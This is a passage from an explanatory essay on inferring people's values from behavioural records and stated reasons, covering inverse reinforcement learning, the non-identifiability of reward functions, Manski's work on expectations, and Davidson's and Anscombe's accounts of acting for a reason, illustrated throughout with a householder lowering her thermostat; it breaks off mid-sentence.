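# Inferring human values from observed behaviour and stated reasons

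## Values, choices and stated reasons

Value inference means working out from evidence which values matter to a person and in what order. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it because a system that acts on people's behalf, or tells a government what citizens want, needs some account of what those people care about. Two kinds of evidence are available. A behavioural record is stored data on what someone did, such as sensor readings, device logs, purchases, or choices on a platform. A stated reason is the answer a person gives when asked why they did something.

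If a woman turns her heating down from 20 degrees to 17 on winter evenings, her home's sensor log will record the time, the temperature and the new setting. The entries would look the same whether she did it to save money or to cut her emissions. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) describe the same ambiguity for someone who has just installed solar panels. That person may have bought them for sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither. The researchers argue that a policy-maker drafting solar subsidies should want to know which, because the trade-off behind the choice also matters for later decisions.

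### Values, preferences and rankings

A value is a lasting standard, such as thrift or care for nature, that a person treats as a source of reasons across many situations. This definition draws on psychology and philosophy, which stress different parts of it.

In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) summarises his psychological theory of basic values. He describes values as beliefs that are closely tied to feeling and refer to goals people find desirable. Unlike norms and attitudes, values apply across actions and situations. People use them as standards for judging what is good or bad, justified or illegitimate. Each person ranks values by importance, and because almost any action involves more than one value, the relative importance of those values guides what the person does. Schwartz names ten broad values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting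 ones opposite each other. For example, power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence.

He adds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, except when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. This matters a good deal for anyone who plans to ask people about their values. In the heating case, thrift and concern for the climate are both reasons to turn the heating down. She is likely to notice a conflict between either of them and a warm room, but she may never have had occasion to compare thrift with concern for the climate.

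The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing is a distinctive attitude that cannot be reduced to desiring a thing or believing it valuable, according to Garthoff's review of his *Equality and Tradition*. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, one can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for oneself. For Scheffler, valuing something also involves a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons when they are relevant to a decision. Someone who values privacy will give weight to how a proposed action would affect her privacy.

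Schwartz says that values mostly work unnoticed, while Scheffler ties them to deliberation. The two claims are compatible if valuing is a disposition. A woman can be disposed to count the gas bill as a reason whenever the question comes up, even if it does not come up on most evenings. But this makes her values harder to infer from her stated reasons, because on an evening when she does not deliberate, she may have no weighing of reasons to report afterwards. Liscio and colleagues accordingly use Scheffler to support only a conditional claim, that if a person deliberated about values when making a choice, those values can show in the motivation the person gives for it.

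A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, such as 17 degrees over 20 tonight, and may rest on several values or on none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one item with another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. The proposal was influential, but economists have largely declined to follow it in that radical form. The encyclopedia entry points out that whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so the options by themselves are a poor guide to what she is after.

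A value ranking is the order of importance that a person gives to a set of values. (Many papers on value inference call it "value preferences", which is easily confused with preferences over options.) *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a formal version. Each value has two functions, which score from −1 to 1 how good or bad it is to perform an action in a given context and how good or bad it is not to perform it. In a traffic accident, benevolence gives helping a score of 1 and failing to help a score of −1. A value system is a set of values paired with an order of preference among them. For the winter evening, thrift and care for the climate would both give turning the heating down a positive score and comfort would give it a negative one, but the order of the three values would still have to be found.

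A person's values may not always have a complete order. The encyclopedia entry describes incomplete preferences that nobody can resolve because the options can't be measured on a common scale. One controversial case it mentions is whether environmental damage is comparable to monetary loss, which is close to the choice between climate and thrift. Liscio and colleagues (2024) allow for incomplete preferences by using partial orders, which can leave two values unranked.

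A person's ranking of values can also change with context. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, goes further, proposing that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If that is right without qualification, an estimate from January's heating log describes January's decisions and may have little to do with a choice of car in June. Prediction would be easier if, as Schwartz holds, the order characterises the individual. An intermediate position, in which people hold fairly stable values but settle their exact order case by case, would fit both the pandemic example and the idea of a lasting standard.

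### What a preference leaves out

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a system should learn a person's values as well as which options they prefer, because it needs the reasons behind those preferences when circumstances change. Standard utility theory treats a preference as a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a decision between the options. The function does not show why the person decides as they do. Economists have found this very useful, since it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it.

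Sotala's example is land ownership. Under traditional American law, a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes raised the question of whether every farmer under a flight path could sue for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that limiting ownership in this way seemed acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A model that contained only the old preference, "ownership extends indefinitely upwards", could not have produced that judgement, because it did not include the rule's purpose.

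The woman with the thermostat could face a smaller change of the same kind. Suppose she moves to a flat where the rent includes heating at a fixed price. If she kept her home cool to save money, she no longer has a reason to sit in a cool room, but if she did it for the climate, her reason still holds. We can't predict from her preference for 17 degrees over 20 alone whether she will turn up the heating.

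Sotala has other objections to the black box. In a task for young children called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, although they understand the rule. Taken literally, their choices imply that they prefer fewer treats. In an interview with Creighton (2019) for *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, Sotala said that "utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior." A model might learn that a driver takes the slow road to avoid a toll, but still fail to predict that he will pay the toll if he has a heart attack and needs to get to hospital.

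An economist could answer part of this by describing the options by their results (pounds, kilograms of carbon dioxide, degrees) rather than by the position of a dial, since a preference over results does carry over to the new flat. But learning how she trades pounds against carbon requires evenings when the cheaper option was not also the lower-carbon one, and the old house provided none. Sotala's own replacement for preferences treats values as concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling through past rewards. He describes it as preliminary and not yet specific enough to yield new predictions, but his criticism of preferences does not depend on it.

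### Four answers to "why"

Asking her why she turned the heating down may not settle the matter, because she could give four quite different answers, and people hardly distinguish between them in everyday speech.

The operative reason is the consideration that moved her to act, whether or not she reports it. Philosophers usually call this a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) points out that a person can see two reasons for an act and be moved by only one of them. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act only on the first reason. Similarly, she may sincerely care about the climate but turn the dial only to lower her bill. The consideration can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, though she has been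 faithful. If the householder has forgotten that her heating comes at a fixed price, the imagined saving still moves her. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be a reason or only an apparent one, but this matters little for learning her values, since acting on the mistaken belief reveals her thrift as well as acting on a true one would.

A person's stated reason is the answer she gives when asked why she made a choice. It may match the operative reason or leave out some or all of it, and how often each happens is an empirical question.

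A justification, in the strict sense, defends the act. She might tell a guest who complains of the cold that people sleep better in a cool house. That may be true, and it may count in favour of a lower setting, even if it played no part in her decision. The encyclopedia's example is a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not the reason she introduced it. Papers on value inference often use "justification" for anything people say about their choices, so the word covers both defences and sincere reports.

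A person's behaviour may also have a causal explanation that includes no reason. A thermostat may lower the temperature at nine o'clock because of its factory settings, or its owner may turn it down out of thirty years' habit. An analyst who took the factory setting as evidence of thrift would mistake the manufacturer's decision for the owner's. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. Many philosophers would deny that he acts for a reason.

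### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technical method for using people's behaviour to infer what they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "after six on a winter evening, set the dial to 17". A sensible agent considers the total reward it can expect as well as the immediate reward, because a chilly hour now may bring a smaller bill later. Textbooks call this expected total a "value", but it has no direct connection with values such as thrift. The term "expected return" avoids this confusion.

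Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards, taking the behaviour as given and looking for a reward function that would account for it. To do so it needs a planner, that is, a model of the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The simplest planner always picks the best action. Real people do not, and a single slip would then contradict the model. Researchers therefore commonly assume noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but never certain:

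P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected return of that action, and the sum runs over every action a′ available to her. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q), where β is zero or greater and sets how reliably she picks the better option.

Suppose that turning the heating down has an expected return of 2 for her and leaving it alone has a return of 1. With β = 1, the two terms are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so she turns it down with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is about 95%. With β = 0, it is 50%, and her behaviour carries no information about what she wants. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the returns, so returns of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1.

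Inference works backwards from choices to values. If she turned the heating down on 27 of 30 logged evenings, the odds are 9 to 1, and an analyst who assumes β = 1 would estimate the gap in expected return as the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. These choices alone are not enough to determine β, or how much of the gap comes from money and how much from the climate.

### The three tasks of value inference

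Estimating one woman's ranking is only part of value inference, which Liscio and colleagues divide into identification, estimation and aggregation in their 2023 framework.

Identification determines which values are relevant in a context. Lists of basic values tend to be too general for this. Schwartz's ten, for example, do not include thrift by name, so a study of household heating that used his list unchanged could not directly record one of the two most likely answers. Aggregation combines many people's rankings into one for a group, which involves an ethical choice as well as a calculation. Abia Alonso and colleagues show that a rule which minimises the total distance between the group's ranking and each person's gives small minorities almost no influence, while a rule which minimises the largest single distance protects the person furthest from the rest and may override the majority.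 In 2025 they knew of only one published method for the task.

Estimation, which lies between these two, determines how a particular person ranks the values that identification has supplied, and it is the subject from here on. It can't account for a value that is missing from the list. The woman with the thermostat might really be moved by a dread of debt that she would never call thrift. If the list contains only thrift, climate and comfort, even a perfect method will get her values wrong.

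## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Even with the right list of values and a sensor log covering every winter evening to the minute, an analyst could not infer the woman's ranking of those values from the log. Turning the dial down can be the best choice under different sets of wants. Her choice also depends on what she believes the lower setting will achieve and how reliably she acts on her wants and beliefs. Observing her in more varied circumstances helps identify her wants, and asking her helps identify her beliefs. Her rationality is the hardest of the three to establish because no amount of observation settles it.

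### Many reward functions fit one behaviour

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. A reward function is not identifiable from behaviour in a single setting. In the extreme case, a reward function gives zero to everything, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is then optimal. An algorithm that looks for any reward function consistent with the behaviour can therefore always return this one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named such degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. Early methods addressed it by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero function but adds no evidence about what the person wants.

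The heating log has a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose an evening at 17 degrees saves 50 pence and one kilogram of carbon dioxide compared with an evening at 20, and the chill reduces the woman's reward by 1 unit. Her choice of 17 degrees on 27 evenings out of 30 implied a gap in expected return of about 2.2. If she cares only about money and values a pound at 6.4 units, the gap is 0.5 × 6.4 − 1 = 2.2. If she cares only about the climate and values a kilogram at 3.2 units, the gap is 1 × 3.2 − 1 = 2.2. Any mixture of the two motives that values the savings at 3.2 units per evening in total fits equally well. Observing another thousand evenings in the same house would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but would not identify the mixture.

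Moving to the flat with fixed-price heating would quickly distinguish the motives. The gap for a purely thrifty woman would fall to −1, so she would turn the dial down on about 27% of evenings, while a woman who cares about the climate would continue to do so on 90%.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit the general form of this point to Amin and Singh (2016), who separated representational ambiguity from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. Experimental ambiguity arises from seeing the person in too few environments. An observer can remove it by watching optimal behaviour across a class of environments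 that includes every possible way for actions to lead to outcomes.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reached a related result for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, and so act much like a noisily rational person. They described all the reward functions that lead to a given policy, and showed that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, removes the ambiguity. (The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts when it arrives later.) Researchers can't change a householder's discount factor as an engineer can change a robot's, so they have to wait for house moves and new tariffs, or pay for an experiment.

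### What she believes

Economists usually study the problem as revealed preference analysis, which infers from people's choices how they decide, then predicts what they will choose elsewhere. Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that choices alone are not enough for this when people are unsure of the outcomes, because many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices.

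In the heating example, the woman acts on the saving she expects, which may be far from the 50 pence she actually saves. If she values a pound at 6.4 units and knows the true saving, it is worth 3.2 units to her. The saving she expects is also worth 3.2 units if she values a pound at only 0.64 units but believes she saves £5 an evening. The log would be the same in both cases, although she cares ten times as much about money in the first.

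Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists had taken as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski considered six imaginary types of proposer, each combining one of two motives with one of three expectations. Their best offers for a sum of $100 are as follows.

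| What the proposer expects | Best offer if she cares only about her own payoff | Best offer if she cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half the money | $25 | $50 |
| The chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| The chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

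Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are purely selfish.

A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can lead a researcher to miss one of their values entirely. Manski showed this for decisions about going to college. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account, the researcher may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

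The usual response is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible in most cases, since ordinary people face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them, and economists disagree about the returns to education. He proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. Economists who run surveys have increasingly done this since the early 1990s, asking about losing a job, falling victim to crime or next year's income, for example. They could ask the woman with the thermostat how much she thinks a cool evening saves.

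Asking people for probabilities is a narrower use of questions than asking someone why she acted as she did. Manski mentions people's descriptions of how they make decisions as another possible source of data, but leaves them aside because he has no experience with them. He also mostly assumes that people believe the probabilities they report.

Some economists think that choices can reveal both expectations and preferences. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) dropped the assumption of rational expectations and showed that, within a model of repeated choices among a few options, an analyst can recover both from how often people choose each option. They applied the method to women's decisions about paid work. An analyst can therefore separate beliefs from values given a model of how the two combine to produce a choice, but that model is difficult to justify.

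### An unknown planner

According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms in the field use one of three standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, and all three effectively assume that people are optimal apart from some noise. The article concludes that these models are wrong in most situations. People's mistakes are often systematic, as when someone forgets the thermostat every Friday. It would be better to learn the planner, which maps reward to behaviour, from the data along with the reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this is possible.

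They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The analyst must infer R and p from π. To isolate the difficulty, they assume that the analyst already knows the environment and the whole policy, and so can predict everything the person would do and would learn nothing more by watching her.

Any reward function is then compatible with her behaviour. For example, a reward function that strongly favours sitting in a room at 30 degrees can be paired with a planner that outputs her actual routine whatever reward function it receives. The pair reproduces her behaviour exactly, and the same construction works for every other reward function, which proves the claim.

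An assistant that doesn't know a person's reward function can leave her much worse off than she could have been. Regret is the gap between the return she could have had and the return she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that for any policy the assistant adopts without knowing her reward function, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

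Some very simple explanations are just as bad as the passion for 30 degrees, which might seem contrived, so insisting on the simplest explanation that fits is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann build three of these "degenerate" pairs from the policy itself. Suppose her policy is to turn the dial down on winter evenings and leave it alone at all other times.

One pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that produces this routine whatever the reward function is. If this pair is correct, she wants nothing and follows the routine mechanically.

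Another pair combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 to any other. Turning the dial down scores 1 on a winter evening, so she turns it down, and leaving it alone scores 1 on a July afternoon, so she leaves it alone. Under this pair, she is perfectly rational and her only aim is to perform her own routine.

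The remaining pair reverses both signs. On this account she hates everything she does, and her planner is anti-greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the lowest score. Turning the dial down on a winter evening now scores −1 and leaving it scores 0, so she turns it down.

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, so testing them on new data would not show that they are wrong. They do harm when a machine acts on the reward function. An assistant that used the empty reward would have no reason to prefer any temperature. With the reward for routine, it would copy everything she does, including her mistakes. With the reversed reward, it would leave the heating up on winter evenings and turn it down the rest of the time.

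### Why simplicity does not settle it

A simplicity prior gives shorter explanations a higher probability before any data are observed. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that program. A line or two of code can turn the policy into a planner that ignores the reward function, or into a reward function that gives 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. The greedy planner that goes with this reward function is a short loop.

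The sign-reversed version of the true pair also fits the observed behaviour. For any planner p, the planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the woman wants to save money and usually manages to, her behaviour also fits an account of about the same length in which she wants to waste money and usually fails.

Both results are proven, assuming the programming language can express these few operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and everything else has a very long code, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is true.

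Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements of her rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable account must contain a lot of numerical detail about biases. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, for example, digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between and within cultures, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

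These arguments establish less than the proofs do. A reasonable account of a human being is long, but so is the human policy, and the question is whether the account is longer than the shortest program for that policy. If people's behaviour comes from something like wants and a planner, the shortest program might itself contain the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program. The proofs do not rule this out. But the true pair would be shorter by only a few lines of code, and its sign-reversed version would be about as short. The proofs are enough to show that a simplicity prior cannot be relied on to find the right answer, though showing that it favours the wrong one requires the conjecture.

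Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the degenerate pairs still do well if a program's running time counts as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out these three pairs, but it would still allow hybrids that use one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

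### How people manage it

This argument may seem too strong, because people work out what others want every day, mostly from what they do, and tend to agree about it. A neighbour who sees the woman turn her dial down will assume she wants a lower gas bill, and won't consider that she might hate saving money.

Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation, because their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. They call these normative assumptions, meaning premises about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

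The reply explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Two neighbours who both assume that nobody likes waste will explain the woman's behaviour the same way whether or not the explanation is true of her, so the second opinion adds little to the first. People with different assumptions also interpret behaviour differently. In a 1984 study by Miller, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A neighbour could ask the woman, but treating her answer as evidence requires its own normative assumption.

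A poker example from the same paper shows how much our conclusions about someone's values depend on these assumptions. Alice has a strong hand, and she calls after Bob has been betting confidently. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but in both cases she acts rationally given her estimate of his hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code to see which explanation is right, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann remark that we would already be making a great many normative assumptions by then.

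### Building the assumptions in

Weak assumptions can rule out the strangest explanations. If the woman does better than chance at getting what she wants, she does not hate saving money. If she cares about results such as warmth and money rather than the position of a dial, she does not follow her routine for its own sake. But neither assumption helps to decide whether she wants to save money or protect the climate, so researchers who want a definite answer have to assume more.

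In two 2015 papers, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe them, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed that noisy rationality fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the method treats the mistake as a preference. They wrote particular biases into the planner, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and used Bayesian inference to estimate biases and preferences together. A hyperbolic discounter discounts rewards steeply over the next few hours and more gently after that, so at breakfast she may plan to keep the house cool that evening, then turn the heating up at nine. A model that includes this bias can treat the nine o'clock change as a lapse and still infer that she values thrift. It has to assume that it includes the right biases and that she otherwise pursues a stable goal. However, the same log would also fit a woman who sensibly decided at nine that the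 room was too cold.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes an assumption about how values relate to each other. His starting point is that people care about far more than they ever have occasion to show. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. People can nevertheless guess this about a total stranger, because a scorpion threatens things that the stranger presumably values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines could infer values from other values in the same way, since people value many things as means to something else. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

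V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and the impact on each further outcome xᵢ is the expected value of xᵢ if o happens minus its expected value if o does not.

In the heating example, suppose a cool evening is worth −1 in itself, a low bill 8 and a high bill 0. If the woman thinks that cool evenings raise the chance of a low bill from 40% to 80%, their impact is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and a cool evening is worth −1 + 3.2 = 2.2 to her overall. In the fixed-price flat, the impact is zero, so a cool evening is worth −1 overall and the model predicts that she will turn the heating up. The formula includes the reasons behind a preference, which Sotala found missing from utility functions.

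De Font-Reaulx's proposal is a conceptual argument that has not been tested experimentally. It assumes that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value whatever they think serves their ends. A machine using the proposal would also need to know what people think serves their ends. Inferring means from ends works well under those conditions, but inferring ends from means is less reliable because the same means can serve several ends. Someone who values a cool house may want a lower bill, lower emissions or both, so the original ambiguity about values recurs at the level of ends. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that many values can produce the same behaviour, and relies on prior information about the person to narrow them down.

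Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested a structured model on data from a game in which a chooser picks one of two ways to divide points between herself and a passive stranger. Her utility depends on her own payoff, the stranger's payoff, and how far she is behind or ahead. The model starts from a spread of weights on these factors typical of the population, assumes noisy rationality, and updates the weights after each choice. In the standard game, the total is fixed, so giving more to a poorer stranger also narrows the gap, and the choice doesn't distinguish generosity from a dislike of inequality. The researchers drew the payoffs at random so that different motives would lead to different choices.

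In simulations, the model's estimates of the artificial choosers' altruism had a correlation of 0.886 with the true settings after 24 rounds. The correlation was closer to 0.8 when the choosers were very erratic. The artificial choosers followed the same kind of utility function and choice rule that the model assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

The researchers also asked 83 people to predict the choices of four programmed characters. A model that adjusted continuous weights matched their predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types. This supports the idea that people use a good deal of built-in structure to read each other, but it does not show that the structure is correct for real choosers, whose true weights nobody knows. When 73 people played against each other, the fitted weights suggested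 that most cared about a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily.

One of the programmed characters, the "masochistic" one, always chose the lower payoff for itself. The model treats this as a negative weight on the character's own payoff. A selfish character with an anti-greedy planner would make the same choices, but the model rules out that explanation by assuming that a character is always more likely to choose a better option. This assumption is normative, and most people would probably accept it.

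### The same answer from different values

People's positions on social questions might reveal more than simple choices about points. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations. For each question, participants picked the relevant values, ranked them, and then wrote a response. The resulting dataset, Re³Culture, contains each position and the values the person gave for it.

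The researchers looked for pairs of people who gave similar answers but had different rankings. In their main example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both want to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean wants information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant stresses public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic. Because the researchers selected such pairs, the example shows that they exist but not how common they are.

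People's preferences between chatbot answers were also a poor guide to their values. In PRISM, an existing collection of conversations, users had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations from conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Users may not have mentioned all their reasons, but a system that assumed every preference reflected the user's values would often be wrong.

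People's general ranking of values barely predicted how they ranked values in a concrete situation. Participants' scores on a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values put pairs of values in the same order as their situational rankings only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The low agreement may partly be due to the language model that translated the situational values into Schwartz's terms.

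In another test in the study, a language model judged whether each written response fitted its author's ranking of values. About 35% of the responses reflected the order of the values, and another 60% fitted the values but left their order unresolved. The researchers then swapped the top two values in each ranking without changing the responses. The share of responses that fitted fell from 95.3% to 84.5%, and they take this as evidence that the order carries information. It carries some, but more than four in five responses still fitted the wrong order, even with their written justifications.

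## Finding the reason that caused an action

If the woman with the thermostat cares about both her bill and her emissions, we still have to find out which was her operative reason. This looks like a question about causes, which we usually answer by changing one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. But philosophers have disagreed about whether reasons are causes.

### Having a reason and acting for it

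In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that reasons for action could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, credits Donald Davidson with overturning that consensus. Davidson (2001) reprinted his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in *Essays on Actions and Events*.

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls the attitude and the belief together a primary reason. Pro attitudes include both lasting values and passing fancies. For example, someone's primary reason for turning down the heating could be thrift and the belief that a lower setting saves money, or concern for the climate and the belief that a lower setting cuts emissions.

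Davidson's argument depends on cases like hers, in which a person has two reasons for an action and may have acted on only one. Thrift and concern for the climate both make sense of what the woman did, so if she acted on only one of them, something else must distinguish it from the other. Davidson holds that the difference between "she turned it down and wanted to save money" and "she turned it down because she wanted to save money" is that in the second case the primary reason caused the action.

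Some of Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn. Davidson replied that the driver might have had a reason to signal but raised his arm for some other reason, so the pattern does not explain what makes a reason the one he acted on. He admitted that the best argument for his own causal account was the lack of a satisfactory alternative.

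Other opponents objected that causes work through laws, and that no law connects wanting to save money with turning down the heating. Davidson pointed out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. An analyst could likewise be right about why the woman turned down the heating one evening without a general theory of when people do so. Predicting her behaviour is harder, because a predictive theory would have to weigh each reason against many other considerations.

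They also objected that people know their own reasons without needing evidence, which is not how we know about ordinary causes. Davidson agreed that people usually have no evidence about their own reasons, but thought they could still be wrong about them, especially when they have two reasons and find one more flattering.

### Anscombe's account of intention

Elizabeth Anscombe offered a different account in *Intention*. In a passage quoted by Frey (2023), she defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. On this account, Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, the intention is a part or aspect of the act, not a prior event that causes it.

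Suppose we ask a woman why she is turning a thermostat dial, and keep asking why after each answer. She says she is lowering the heating, then that she wants to burn less gas, and finally that she wants to cut her bill. Each answer gives a wider description of the same act. A woman who acted for the climate could give the same answers until the last one. A sensor records only what the two acts have in common, so its data can't distinguish the two women's reasons.

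Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, describes Anscombe's comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective would correct a mismatch by changing his own list. A behavioural record is like the detective's list, and value inference tries to recover the shopper's list from it.

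A follower of Anscombe could use this comparison to answer Davidson. If the woman's aim is to cut her bill, she will change the setting when she learns that it saves nothing, just as the shopper corrects his basket. We would normally expect the same on Davidson's theory. The two accounts disagree about what an intention is, but on both, what she would do if the saving disappeared is evidence about why she acted.

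### Deviant causal chains

A reason can cause a person's movement without the person acting for that reason. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

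The causal chain can also take an unintended route outside the agent's body. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain must roughly match the agent's plan, which was to kill the victim with the bullet. This solves the pig case, but Davidson thought it did not solve the climber's case, because it does not explain how a desire and a belief must combine in the mind to produce an intentional act. He wrote that he despaired of spelling this out.

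This problem is less serious for inferring values than for defining action. If the woman is so worried about her bill that her hand shakes and knocks the dial down, she has not acted to save money, but an analyst who concluded that she cares about money would be right. The example does show that an effect can depend on a person's value even when the person did not act on that value.

### A causal model of one evening

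The considerations so far can be put into a causal model, which lists the possible causes of an action and states how the action depends on them. For the woman's choice between 17 and 20 degrees, a simple version is

gap = m · s + c · e − d + h

The gap is how much more she is drawn to 17 degrees than to 20. Her values are m, the weight she gives to a pound, and c, the weight she gives to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Her beliefs are s and e, the pounds and kilograms she thinks she saves. The symbol d is the discomfort of a cool room, and h is the pull of habit. Context, such as the weather or a visitor, changes s, e and d. Constraints determine whether she has a choice, since she can't choose 20 degrees if she has no money for the meter.

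Davidson's two primary reasons appear as the products m · s and c · e. If she doesn't care about money, or doesn't believe that she saves any, the first product is zero, so saving money can't be her reason.

Correlation fails to separate these products because both savings come from the same unburned gas. If she saves g units of gas, and each unit costs p pounds and releases k kilograms, then s = p · g and e = k · g. Together, the two motives contribute

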